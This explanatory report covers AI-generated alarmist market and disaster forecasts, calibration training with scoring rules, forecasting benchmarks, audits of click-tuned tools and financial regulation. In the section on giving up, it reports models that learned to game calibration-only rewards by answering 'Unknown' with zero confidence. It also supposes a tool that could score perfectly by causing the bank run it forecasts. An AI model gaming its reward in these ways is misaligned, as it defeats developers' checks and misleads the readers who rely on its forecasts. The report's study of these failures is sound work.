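In November 2023, a Chinese investor named Sun Zheyuan used AI to write 17 false articles about a company that makes soda ash, a chemical used to make glass. Four said a boiler failure had stopped production and would take at least six months to repair. Thirteen said an earthquake had damaged the factory. Sun traded soda ash futures at the same time and made 85,000 yuan after fees. In August 2026, regulators confiscated the profit and fined him another 400,000 yuan, according to *警惕AI金融“小作文”！“95后”投资者造谣套利遭重罚* (2026), a report on the Chinese finance site 金融界.

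By the day after publication, the articles had about 8,800 reads in total. Investors asked the company whether the stories were true, and the regulator concluded that Sun had disrupted the futures market. His profit doesn't prove that the articles moved the price, which could have changed for other reasons.

Sun's first four articles were nearly the same, but one of them got 1,749 of their 2,061 reads, or 85%. When text is easy to produce, a publisher can release many versions of an article, and the platform's readers and algorithms determine which one is read most. This has much the same effect as testing drafts, whether or not the publisher intends it. The read counts don't show why one of Sun's articles did so much better than the others, and it may have been the first one the platform recommended.

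Sun's motive was trading profit, so this is a poor example of engagement optimization. In a closer case from May 2026, an internet user surnamed Wang had a language model write an article of about 3,000 Chinese characters on where the country's stock market was heading, then posted it online. The article contained misleading predictions and made-up changes to taxes and trading rules. Police concluded that Wang's basic aim was to earn money from online traffic, according to *网民滥用AI编造股市谣言被处罚* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, 新华网.

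If the police are right, someone published a misleading AI-written forecast to get attention, but that doesn't show that engagement data shaped the text. Wang could have asked for a sensational article, or the model could have produced false rule changes by mistake. The report omits read counts, price effects and whether the article predicted a rise or a fall.

Attracting attention may not earn much money. Regulators punished two other people that year for inventing a story about a company's chip orders, which earned them 119.83 and 173.70 yuan, according to 每日经济新闻's *3年前用AI编造“小作文”获利8.5万，“95后”投资者被罚没48.5万！* (2026). The article doesn't mention whether they used AI.

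### Tsunami videos and a false all-clear

After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia in July 2025, authorities around the Pacific issued tsunami warnings. An AI-generated video that seemed to show huge waves approaching Japan drew more than 39 million views, but the largest wave recorded there was 1.3 metres high, according to Digital Watch's *AI-generated video misleads as tsunami footage in Japan*. Although it isn't a written forecast, such a video works as an alarming prediction during a warning because people on the coast will take it as a sign of what is about to reach them.

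A YouTube channel that specialized in synthetic visuals had posted the video months before the earthquake, so its maker couldn't have tailored it to people's reactions that day. Engagement therefore doesn't explain how the video was made, though it may well explain why so many people saw it after others reposted it and platforms spread it further.

On the same evening, the chatbot Grok wrongly told X users that the tsunami alerts had been cancelled, according to Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that*. For someone on a beach, that mistake could have been more dangerous than the video. It was also reassuring rather than alarming, although X depends on holding people's attention.

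### Why cases can't settle the question

Journalists, fact-checkers and regulators look for AI material that is false and might do harm. They rarely investigate a dull, accurate forecast, or even one that is too reassuring. A collection of the cases they report will therefore contain too many alarming forecasts, whatever AI tools usually produce.

Knowing that most frightening mistakes come from sites funded by clicks wouldn't help much either. If nine in ten AI commentary sites depended on clicks, and all sites published equally often and made the same proportion of frightening mistakes, then nine in ten of those mistakes would come from click-funded sites even though clicks had no effect. Researchers would need to compare error rates between sites with different objectives, but most operators don't publish them.

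Human editors make the cause even harder to identify. In February 2026, 24/7 Wall St. reported a ChatGPT range of $0.80 to $3.00 for XRP, while Crypto News' *New ChatGPT Predicts the Price of XRP, Ethereum and Pi Coin* (2026) reported a ChatGPT forecast of a potential move towards $8 by 2027. The chatbot's version and the exact question may have differed. In November, Daodu (2026) got very different year-end prices from three chatbots for *We Asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok AI Where XRP Ends 2026*. An editor who wants a dramatic headline can reword the question or ask another chatbot, so the pursuit of clicks may exaggerate a published forecast even if no developer has trained the model on clicks. To find out, researchers would need the editor's prompts, the rejected answers, and the traffic figures the editor saw before choosing.

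## Training models to give calibrated forecasts

A developer can reward accuracy directly by training the model on a proper scoring rule. This should push the crash tool's forecast back towards 10% if it drifts to 40%, as long as the reward includes no bonus for attention. Training also needs known outcomes, so much of the research uses quiz questions rather than forecasts.

### Right or wrong at 90%

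*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) trained a model to answer a question and state how likely its answer was to be right. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence scores −0.01. The usual reward for this kind of training is just 1 or 0, so the model is not penalized for sounding certain of a guess.

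If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states a confidence of *q*, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero only when the stated confidence equals *p*. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 at 60% confidence and 0.27 at 90%. Because *p*² grows with *p*, the model also gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that a similar reward works with any proper scoring rule whose penalties are limited in size.

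They tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 20,000 questions that required facts from two passages. They had removed one or both passages from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six unfamiliar sets, including general knowledge, science and maths. The table gives calibration error in percentage points.

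| Reward in training | Right answers, similar questions | Calibration error | Right answers, unfamiliar questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The model trained on correctness alone must have expressed near-total confidence in almost everything, since its accuracy and its calibration error on similar questions add up to 100. Adding the Brier score to the reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. Asking the correctness-only model to reason about its doubts before stating a confidence, without changing the reward, cut the calibration error only from 37 points to 34.

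The remaining 21 points on unfamiliar questions are a serious weakness. On some of those questions, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers added up to more than 100%, much like the estimates of success and failure that Cho and Koshiyama collected.

The loss of accuracy can also be larger. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, tried the same reward on maths problems that included hard competition questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% accuracy, compared with 56.9% after training on correctness alone, while its calibration error was 22 points rather than 40. A Llama model reached 52.1% accuracy rather than 59.5%, and its calibration error fell only from 35 points to 29. Lee and Lee were promoting their own method, which also has the model rate its confidence in its reasoning, and which lost less accuracy. Still, their results suggest that a real training run may stop well short of the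 best possible model under this reward, which is the one the proof describes.

### Training on news events

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) applied scoring rules to forecasts of real events. It used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing, all drawn from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. One question was whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before March 2026. The model received summaries of articles published before a cutoff date, and a separate system used later articles to determine what had happened. This let the researchers train the model on past events without giving it the answers.

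During training, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters, produced eight forecasts for each question. Training made the forecasts that scored above the group's average more likely. If the event happened, the highest forecasts scored best, whether or not they were sensible. The model can learn calibrated probabilities only because it trains on thousands of questions, including many where the highest forecast scores very poorly.

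A seemingly minor choice in the training formula can undo this. The usual version of the method divides each group's scores by their spread, but Turtel and colleagues left that step out to preserve the scoring rule's incentives. Suppose the chance of a crash in any year is 10%, and the crash tool produces two forecasts, 10% and 0%. The 0% forecast scores better by 0.01 in a quiet year, and the 10% forecast scores better by 0.19 in a crash year. Averaged over ten years, the 10% forecast comes out ahead. Dividing by the spread makes those two margins count equally, which puts the 0% forecast ahead because it scores better in nine years out of ten. Training would then push the tool towards forecasting no chance of a crash.

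Turtel and colleagues compared five scoring rules. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The spherical score is another standard rule. The two beta scores give extra weight to errors in a chosen range, either at low probabilities or around 50%.

| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 11.0 |
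| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 4.3 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 5.7 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 5.4 |
| Beta, weighted to low probabilities | 0.168 | 4.5 |
| Beta, weighted to the middle | 0.173 | 9.5 |

The events happened in 28.5% of the test questions, so a forecaster who gave 28.5% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.204. The original model did about 9% better than that, and the model trained on the Brier score did about 19% better. The improvement from training is modest but unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.012 to 0.031 in Brier score.

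More than half of the estimated improvement with the logarithmic and Brier rewards came from reducing bias, a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original did, so the original's forecasts had probably been too high. Spiro found the same bias in three other models. The reduction in bias is the study's most encouraging result for the crash tool, because it suggests that training on outcomes can remove some false alarms unrelated to engagement.

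The ranking of the scoring rules is less reliable, since most of them had only one training run. When Turtel and colleagues ran the logarithmic and Brier rewards three times each, the logarithmic reward had the slightly better average Brier score, 0.165 against 0.166, but individual runs differed by more than that gap. Three of the five researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which offers forecasting models that it can train for a customer's field, and the team built the questions with the company's software. They therefore have a reason to want training on outcomes to look good, though less reason to favour one scoring rule over another.

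A publisher may have its own reason to choose the logarithmic score. If the true chance of a crash is 10%, a forecast of 40% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.09, about eleven times as much as a forecast of 1%, which worsens it by 0.008. Under the logarithmic score, the losses are about 0.23 and 0.14, so the penalty for the false alarm is only about 1.6 times as large. Both scores are best on average when the forecast is 10%, but a model that can't learn to forecast the true chance exactly will probably make different mistakes under each.

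Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested this idea on quiz and maths questions. They designed rewards that all favour honesty but differ in whether they punish overconfidence or underconfidence more. In most of their experiments, the trained models leaned away from whichever error was punished more. A developer can therefore influence whether a model's remaining errors tend towards overconfidence or underconfidence.

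### A perfect score for giving up

Rewarding a model only for calibration, and not for right answers, can make it useless. Tan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, an even smaller model, with the Brier score as its only reward, and its accuracy fell to 0.03% or less on all four sets of questions. Training on the logarithmic score alone had the same effect. Under these rewards, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a stated confidence of zero.

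Without the point for correctness, an answer with a 60% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 60% has an expected reward of −0.24. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets 0, the highest possible reward. An auditor who checked only calibration would find nothing wrong, because the model's stated confidence and accuracy would both be zero.

With the reward that Damani and colleagues used, an honest attempt has an expected reward of *p*², which is never below zero, so giving up has no advantage. But if the developer doubles the Brier penalty, the expected reward becomes *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. The model then does better by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong. Tan and colleagues found signs of this in the accuracy figures for questions with some of the source passages removed.

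| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

Doubling the penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. It barely reduced accuracy on one set of maths problems but cut it to nearly zero on another. A model may not learn to give up during training even when the reward favours it, so a developer could use a faulty reward for some time before noticing.

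A human commentator can exploit the same weakness by choosing easy questions. Someone who forecasts with 99% confidence every week that the stock exchange will open on Monday will have an excellent Brier score, while someone who honestly forecasts crashes will average 0.09 and look worse. The crash tool could learn this trick if its developer let it choose which forecasts to publish and rewarded its average score. Turtel and colleagues avoided the problem by giving every model the same questions. Since the model couldn't change the question or the outcome, a pure Brier reward was safe in their experiment, even though it ruined the model that Tan and colleagues trained.

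A published forecast can sometimes change the outcome, though. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this kind of feedback among the problems that need better methods. Suppose a widely read tool could cause a bank run by announcing that one was certain. The announcement would get a perfect Brier score of 0, while an honest 10% forecast that left depositors calm would average 0.09. Retraining a model on the results of its own published forecasts might teach it to improve its score this way, but training on past events can't, because nothing the model writes can affect them.

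### Outcomes that come late or never

Turtel and colleagues used only questions that covered periods of 7 to 90 days and could be settled clearly. Much market commentary meets neither condition. A forecast of a crash within the year can take twelve months to score, and "the economy is heading for trouble" is too vague to score at all.

A developer could train on faster questions instead, such as whether the market will fall by 5% within a month. That should teach the model some general habits, like not treating every worrying headline as a sign of disaster. But calibration may not carry over to other kinds of questions. Damani and colleagues' model had an error of 3 points on familiar questions and 21 on unfamiliar ones, and none of these studies tested whether a model trained on forecasts of a few weeks is calibrated over a year or more.

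Careful wording can make some vague questions answerable. The ceasefire question required a written agreement signed by representatives of both governments, not an informal understanding or a one-sided pause. This mattered because the articles available to the model were full of optimism. One reported that Ukraine had agreed to a peace proposal with only "minor details" left, though others described Russia ruling out concessions. A model trained on many questions like this can learn how often such announcements lead to a signed agreement.

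Other questions are uncertain because important information is missing, and a single answer with a single confidence can hide the alternatives. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended the earlier reward so that a model gives several answers, each with a probability. In one example, for a patient with a fever who was coughing up blood, the model gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. On a set of medical cases, a measure of how many correct diagnoses the model listed rose from 0.65 to 0.77 with the new training. But the model's first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained to give one answer.

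The same format would suit market scenarios. Several of the chatbot forecasts for XRP described an optimistic case without giving its probability. A model trained to attach a probability to each scenario would have to give one for the $10 case. Somebody must still eventually determine which scenario occurred, so the method helps when information is missing but not when the outcome never becomes clear.

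### Scoring what readers conclude

Even a well-calibrated number can mislead readers if the text around it suggests something else. Most research on AI forecasting does not address this problem. Xu and colleagues, for example, exclude narrative commentary without a scorable forecast, and much market commentary has none.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging a text by the probabilities that readers assign to answers after reading it. The researchers first trained a small model to include statements of confidence in its paragraphs, then used reinforcement learning with a simulated reader that answered questions related to each text. The reward was higher when the reader's probabilities matched the correct answers. Answers based on this model's texts were better calibrated than answers based on texts from models trained only to be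 factual, and accuracy was similar. The questions were about existing facts, but the same reward could be used with questions about future events.

This reward would penalize the crash tool for vague wording as well as exaggeration. Suppose the true chance of a crash this year is 10%, and the tool says "a crash this year is a serious risk." If half of readers take that to mean 10% and half take it to mean 50%, the two groups' average Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.25, for an overall average of 0.17. "About one in ten" would score 0.09 if everybody took it literally. The tool would therefore do better by giving the number, even if "serious risk" sounds more prudent.

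The weak point is the simulated reader, which could misjudge how people interpret wording, just as the models that Jung and An tested often misjudged which headlines people would click. If it took "serious risk" to mean 10% while most people took it to mean 50%, training would allow a phrase that frightens people. A developer would need to ask real readers for their estimates from time to time and correct the simulation.

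Damani and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues that bases a model's reward on how confident a listener thinks it is. Tan and colleagues mention a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues that attaches a confidence score to every sentence and compares it with a judgment of whether the sentence is true. Scoring sentences shows developers more precisely where a text goes wrong. But it would miss the problem with an article that contained ten true sentences about past crashes and one accurate sentence putting this year's risk at 10%. Readers might finish the article expecting disaster, and only a reward based on what they conclude would detect this.

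### How models compare with expert forecasters

The best AI forecasting programs are now close to expert human forecasters, and may be ahead on some kinds of question. Wilson reports that on Metaculus, the team of top programs trailed the professionals by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. The gap shrank to 1.25 points in spring 2026, small enough to be due to chance, and the latest result, from summer 2026, was a near-tie.

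The best individual professionals still have an edge. When Metaculus ranked people and programs together, they took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten a season earlier. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in a separate Metaculus contest, an AI program was in first place on 20 August and programs held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but has since changed his mind.

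ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasting, provides similar evidence. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models, so its score reflects much more than a single model's training. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions drawn from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

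However, the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute uses statistics to estimate how those forecasters would have done on newer questions. It acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the comparison is unfair to people. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. The 2024 forecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters usually do better in teams. Good Judgment also points out that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, which suggests the model was largely copying them.

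Copying market prices could matter most when markets panic. Good Judgment says that after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung sharply to imply that US interest rates would stop rising. Its superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. An AI tool that relied on those prices would have passed the market's overreaction on to its readers. But this is one case, chosen by a company that sells forecasts, and market prices are usually hard to beat.

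*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared ForecastBench's forecasters with the market prices they had been given. By 11 August, 442 of them had scored worse than those prices, and none had clearly beaten them once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so their tie on these questions may mean only that both stayed near the price. If an event already has a busy market, a commentary publisher could match nearly all of these systems by printing the market's probability.

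## Objectives and checks for news and market commentary tools

A publisher with a well-calibrated forecasting model still needs readers, and would probably lose some if it ignored engagement. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds. Over the next three months, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). Most designs for a better commentary tool therefore still use engagement but limit what it can change.

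### Fixing the forecast before the wording

The crash tool could use one model to forecast and another to write. The forecasting model, trained on outcomes, would record a probability, a size and a deadline, such as a 10% chance of a fall of at least 30% by 31 December. The writing model would then draft several articles, and a checker would discard any draft that conveyed a different forecast. The tool would use click data to choose among the remaining drafts, but would never pass that data to the forecasting model.

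No publisher appears to have reported testing this whole design. The closest system in use is Baidu's headline system, which penalizes unfaithful headlines and still keeps about three-fifths of the gain in predicted clicks. Forecasts could lose more of that gain if readers like the exaggeration itself.

The checker will miss some exaggerations, and choosing drafts by clicks tends to select the ones it misses, so a publisher that tests more drafts needs a better checker. In the earlier example, a publisher choosing among sixteen drafts printed an overstatement 56% of the time. A checker that caught nine overstatements in ten would cut that to about 8%. With the same checker and only one draft, the figure would be 0.5%.

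Fixing the probability also doesn't control how much an article emphasizes a crash. An article could correctly report a 10% chance of one, then spend the next eight paragraphs on what it would do to the reader's pension.

### Surveys and returning readers

Cunningham and colleagues think the most promising near-term options are surveys about individual items and better measures of quality. A platform can also aim for retention (whether people keep coming back) rather than clicks. The researchers describe three changes whose early and later effects differed.

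| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube began counting viewing time as well as clicks (2012) | Clicks fell | Retention rose |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Viewing time down 0.5% after three weeks | Viewing time higher than in a comparison group after three months |
| Facebook removed several quality measures for a random group of users | Activity up after one month, with about 0.4% more posts seen | Activity lower after two years |

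Platforms often decide whether to launch a feature after testing it for one or two weeks. In all three cases, a test that short would probably have favoured the more sensational ranking. Where figures are available, the early loss from restraint was half a percent or less. But these results come from company statements and leaked documents, and a company has little reason to publicize restraint that permanently lost it users. They also concern clickbait and tabloid videos, not forecasts.

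A small publisher would struggle to copy this approach. To detect a rise in subscription renewals from 80% to 81%, it would need about 25,000 subscribers for each version of its tool.

Surveys produce results sooner. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used them, mostly by training a model to predict users' answers. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users were likely to call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Ranking Twitter feeds by what users said they wanted to see also reduced the anxiety in those feeds. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

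The predictions are rough. One platform reported that their correlation with users' actual answers was typically 0.2, so they account for about 4% of the variation. Answers also depend on the wording, since "Does this post make you angry?" and "Would this post make people angry?" can produce very different results. More basically, readers can't judge a forecast on the day they read it. A publisher could ask them after the forecast's deadline whether the article had given them a fair idea of the risk, though many will have forgotten the article by then.

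As a compromise, a publisher could stop using clicks to rank forecasts but keep using them for recipes and sport, so that any loss of engagement would affect only part of the site. Facebook made a similar change in 2021, when it stopped promoting political posts based on predicted comments and shares but kept using those predictions elsewhere.

### Odds beside the story

Some newsrooms now show prediction-market odds next to their reporting. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents for a contract that pays $1 suggests a 36% chance. CNN and CNBC signed deals with Kalshi, the largest such market, in December 2025, according to *How Kalshi infects the news* (Rupar and Legum, 2026). CBS News put Kalshi's odds beside its own polls before the November 2026 midterm elections and called the company its "prediction market sponsor", according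 to *CBS Touts Integration of Kalshi, Their “Prediction Market Sponsor,” Into Election Coverage* (Zhang, 2026). The sports site The Athletic was in talks with Kalshi in August, which worried some staff at its parent, the New York Times Company, according to *The Times’ Kalshi Gamble* (Darcy, 2026).

In a Columbia Journalism Review interview, *Kalshi’s Tarek Mansour wants to “depolarize the conversation”*, Mansour, Kalshi's chief executive, argues that people should see polls, votes, fundraising and odds together and make up their own minds. If the crash tool printed a market's 10% probability beside "a crash is a serious risk", readers would at least know what "serious" meant.

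For most of the midterm campaign, prediction markets were no more accurate than statistical election forecasts, according to a *New York Times* analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). They did better close to election day, when polls and forecasts had gone stale. *Prediction markets vs. polls* (Williams, 2026) reports that the markets also largely beat late polls at picking the winners of several key races, but it was published by Fox, which has its own partnership with Kalshi. Picking winners is also a weak test of accuracy, because it counts a 51% favourite the same as a 99% favourite.

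Prediction-market odds also aren't independent of polls. Political scientists interviewed for Croucher's *Midterm polls, prediction markets ride "blue wave" to death or glory* (2026) think the odds largely reflect the polls. A viewer who sees them agree may think two separate methods have confirmed the result. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article that reported big election surprises earlier that year in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin, but a few surprises don't show that the odds were badly calibrated.

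Newsrooms can exaggerate odds. In January 2026 the price of a Kalshi contract on the United States buying part of Greenland during Donald Trump's term rose from 12% to 36% in six days. CNN's data analyst marvelled at the rise on air. He and his co-host also described a 43% chance that Trump would acquire part of Greenland by any means as high, although 43% means it probably won't happen. In June CNBC reported in a headline that traders said two candidates for mayor of Los Angeles "will advance" to a runoff, but one of them didn't. CNBC had presented a probability as a certainty, the same error as writing "the crash is coming".

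The partnerships create their own incentive. CNBC owns a small stake in Kalshi and earns money when its viewers become Kalshi customers, and Rupar and Legum found at least 22 cases where it covered prediction markets without disclosing this. A market whose odds have just tripled makes betting look more exciting than one whose odds haven't moved. No newsroom appears to have published the effect of displaying odds on viewing or reading time, so displaying them may not reduce engagement.

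Where there is no actively traded market, a publisher can show a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. A sentence like "Crashes of this size have happened in about one year in ten" is easy to add and hard to sensationalize. However, someone has to decide which events count as similar, and a base rate misleads when conditions change. For example, a base rate from the previous decade would have made many accurate forecasts of AI progress look absurd.

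### Publishing the score

A publisher could also print its tool's record beside each new forecast. Metaculus already publishes scores for forecasting programs, and 24/7 Wall St. revisited the XRP forecasts it had compared in February. In theory, a visible record should discourage exaggeration because attention would depend partly on accuracy. Nobody seems to have tested this in a news product, or tested whether readers click less when they can see past mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found no strong evidence on how transparency affects retention.

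A forecasting record can easily make a tool look better than it is. To be worth publishing, the record has to include every forecast, saved and dated before the outcome, and compare the tool with a simple benchmark on the same questions, such as the base rate or the market price. The tool then gets no credit for easy questions, such as whether the stock exchange will open on Monday, because the benchmark scores just as well on them. If a tool that predicts crashes averages 0.085 on questions where the base rate averages 0.090, and lower scores are better, the tool is about 6% better than the base rate.

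The record should also cover all of a publisher's tools, including those it has closed. Otherwise, a company could launch ten tools, close the nine with the worst scores and advertise the remaining one, whose good record could be mostly luck.

### Calibrated but one-sided

None of these checks on accuracy prevents a tool from covering only disasters. Suppose an editor writes 400 questions about possible events in the coming year, half about losses and half about gains, and each event has a 10% chance of happening. The tool publishes forecasts on 36 of the losses and 4 of the gains, giving 10% each time, and four of the 40 events happen. Its calibration is perfect, but it was nine times as likely to publish a forecast on a question about a loss as on one about a gain.

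An auditor therefore has to measure coverage separately, against a list of questions the editor wrote before seeing any clicks. The auditor can then compare the share of loss questions on the list (50%) with the share among published forecasts (90%). The auditor should repeat the comparison by views, because the platform or home page selects again from the published forecasts. If each loss forecast gets three times as many views as each gain forecast, 96% of the views go to loss forecasts.

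An average across readers can hide those who see the most alarming coverage. Cunningham and colleagues mention a YouTube change aimed at the 5% of users who saw the most "unhealthy" content. A publisher with a personalized app could similarly measure the coverage shown to its most exposed 5% of readers.

Comparing two versions of a tool that choose from the same list of predictions is easier to defend than expecting an equal split between gains and losses. An equal split isn't necessarily right, because a possible bank failure may deserve more attention than a possible record high, and people need warnings more than they need good news about things they can't affect. If losses make up 90% of the predictions published by the version tuned for clicks and 60% of those published by the other, the tuning has probably changed the coverage, even if people disagree about the ideal percentage.

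### An audit with 400 questions

To test the forecasts themselves, an auditor would have both versions answer all 400 questions, each with a deadline and a clear rule for deciding what happened. Suppose 40 of the events (10%) happen, and the forecasts average 12% for the ordinary version and 19% for the version tuned for clicks.

The auditor first has to allow for luck. If each event independently has a 10% chance of happening, the standard error, or typical chance error, in the share that happen is √(0.1 × 0.9/400), which is 1.5 percentage points. The ordinary version is 2 points too high, or 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be due to luck. The other version is 9 points too high, or six standard errors, which would almost never happen by luck. A more cautious auditor might calculate the standard error as if the true chance were 19%. That gives about 2 points, so the 9-point gap is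 still more than four standard errors.

Because both versions answered the same questions, the 7-point difference between them doesn't depend on the outcomes. We need the outcomes to tell which version was closer to the truth. If 19% of the events had happened, tuning for clicks would have improved the average forecast.

Market events are rarely independent, though. One bad week could settle dozens of questions about share prices, bank failures and currencies. If the 400 questions form 20 groups of 20, and outcomes within each group have correlation *r*, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 19*r*).

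| Correlation within groups | Standard error | Ordinary version, 2 points too high | Click-tuned version, 9 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 points | 1.3 standard errors | 6.0 standard errors |
| 0.3 | 3.9 points | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 6.7 points | 0.3 | 1.3 |

If outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the 400 questions provide only as much information as about 60 independent ones, and the evidence against the click-tuned version weakens from overwhelming to fairly good. If all the questions in each group resolve the same way, the evidence nearly disappears, because a quiet year could explain the gap. The auditor can reduce the problem by spreading questions over different subjects, countries and months, which helps much more than adding questions about the same market.

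An average of 19% also doesn't show that the tool is alarming. The tool might give 19% to both losses and gains, which would mean it overpredicts events of every kind, as several language models do. If it gives 28% to losses and 10% to gains, the average is still 19%, but it exaggerates only the losses. The auditor therefore has to report losses and gains separately. Training several copies of each version would also help, since two training runs can differ for reasons unrelated to clicks.

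Most commentary doesn't state a probability, so the auditor could ask several readers from the intended audience to estimate how likely the event is after reading each item. These readers must not know which version produced each item. A reader who expects the click-tuned version to exaggerate may take "a serious risk" to mean 40% in that version and 30% in the other. A bias of that size on most items could produce the entire 7-point difference. The auditor should remove logos and other clues, mix the items in random order, and collect the estimates before the outcomes are known. When an article does state a probability, comparing it with the readers' estimates shows how much the surrounding text changed the message.

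### Rules on exaggerated forecasts

American brokers already work under a ban on exaggeration. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its rule *2210. Communications with the Public* forbids "any exaggerated or unwarranted claim, opinion or forecast" and requires balanced treatment of risks and potential benefits. The ban applies to optimistic forecasts as well as alarming ones, so "this rally has years to run" could break it as easily as "the crash is coming".

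Brokers that use AI must still follow FINRA's rules. In *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), FINRA reminds firms that these rules are meant to be technology neutral, and its answers to common questions add that what a firm's chatbot writes to investors must meet the same content standards. However, a senior supervisor doesn't have to approve general market commentary in advance if it promotes no product or service. An AI-written daily note could therefore reach customers before a senior supervisor has read it, although the firm would still have to supervise the process.

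Besides banning exaggeration, Rule 2210 generally forbids brokers to predict investment performance, with exceptions such as research-report price targets that have a reasonable basis. According to the SEC's notice of a proposed change, the ban is meant to protect investors who may not understand the limits of projections. The rule's wording doesn't make clear whether an honest 10% crash forecast counts as predicting performance, so a cautious broker might leave it out.

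In October 2026 the SEC approved another exception, for projected performance and targeted returns. According to Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, firms using it must have procedures to make sure a projection suits its intended audience, explain its assumptions and risks, and keep records of its source. FINRA doesn't intend the exception for mass audiences, and the ban on exaggeration still applies. State regulators had asked for stronger protection, including procedures to ensure that ordinary investors who receive projections have the expertise to understand them, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance*.

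FINRA's rules bind only its member firms, so a finance site or YouTube channel that isn't a broker can publish "the crash is coming" without breaking Rule 2210. The rule also applies to individual communications, so it doesn't clearly cover a tool that writes only about disasters if each article is balanced.

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation requires people who produce or spread investment recommendations, not only brokers, to present them objectively and disclose conflicts of interest. A supplementing regulation from 2016 requires them to label forecasts and price targets clearly and state the main assumptions. Professional producers must also list their recommendations from the previous 12 months, with any price targets, which gives readers a partial track record without accuracy scores. These duties fall on whoever issues the recommendation, and neither regulation exempts AI-written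 material. However, a vague article about trouble in the economy may not count as a recommendation.

The EU's AI Act requires disclosure when AI wrote a text published to inform people about matters of public interest. Under the Act's original timetable, this requirement was to start in August 2026. It doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Readers also couldn't judge from a label whether the forecast was any good.

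A different law, the Digital Services Act, covers ranking. Online platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations. The largest, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess the risks their systems create and offer at least one way of ranking that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The law covers AI-written posts like anything else platforms recommend, but it generally doesn't cover a publisher that ranks only its own articles. A platform can also rank by engagement without profiling, for example by showing everybody the market crash story that got the most clicks.
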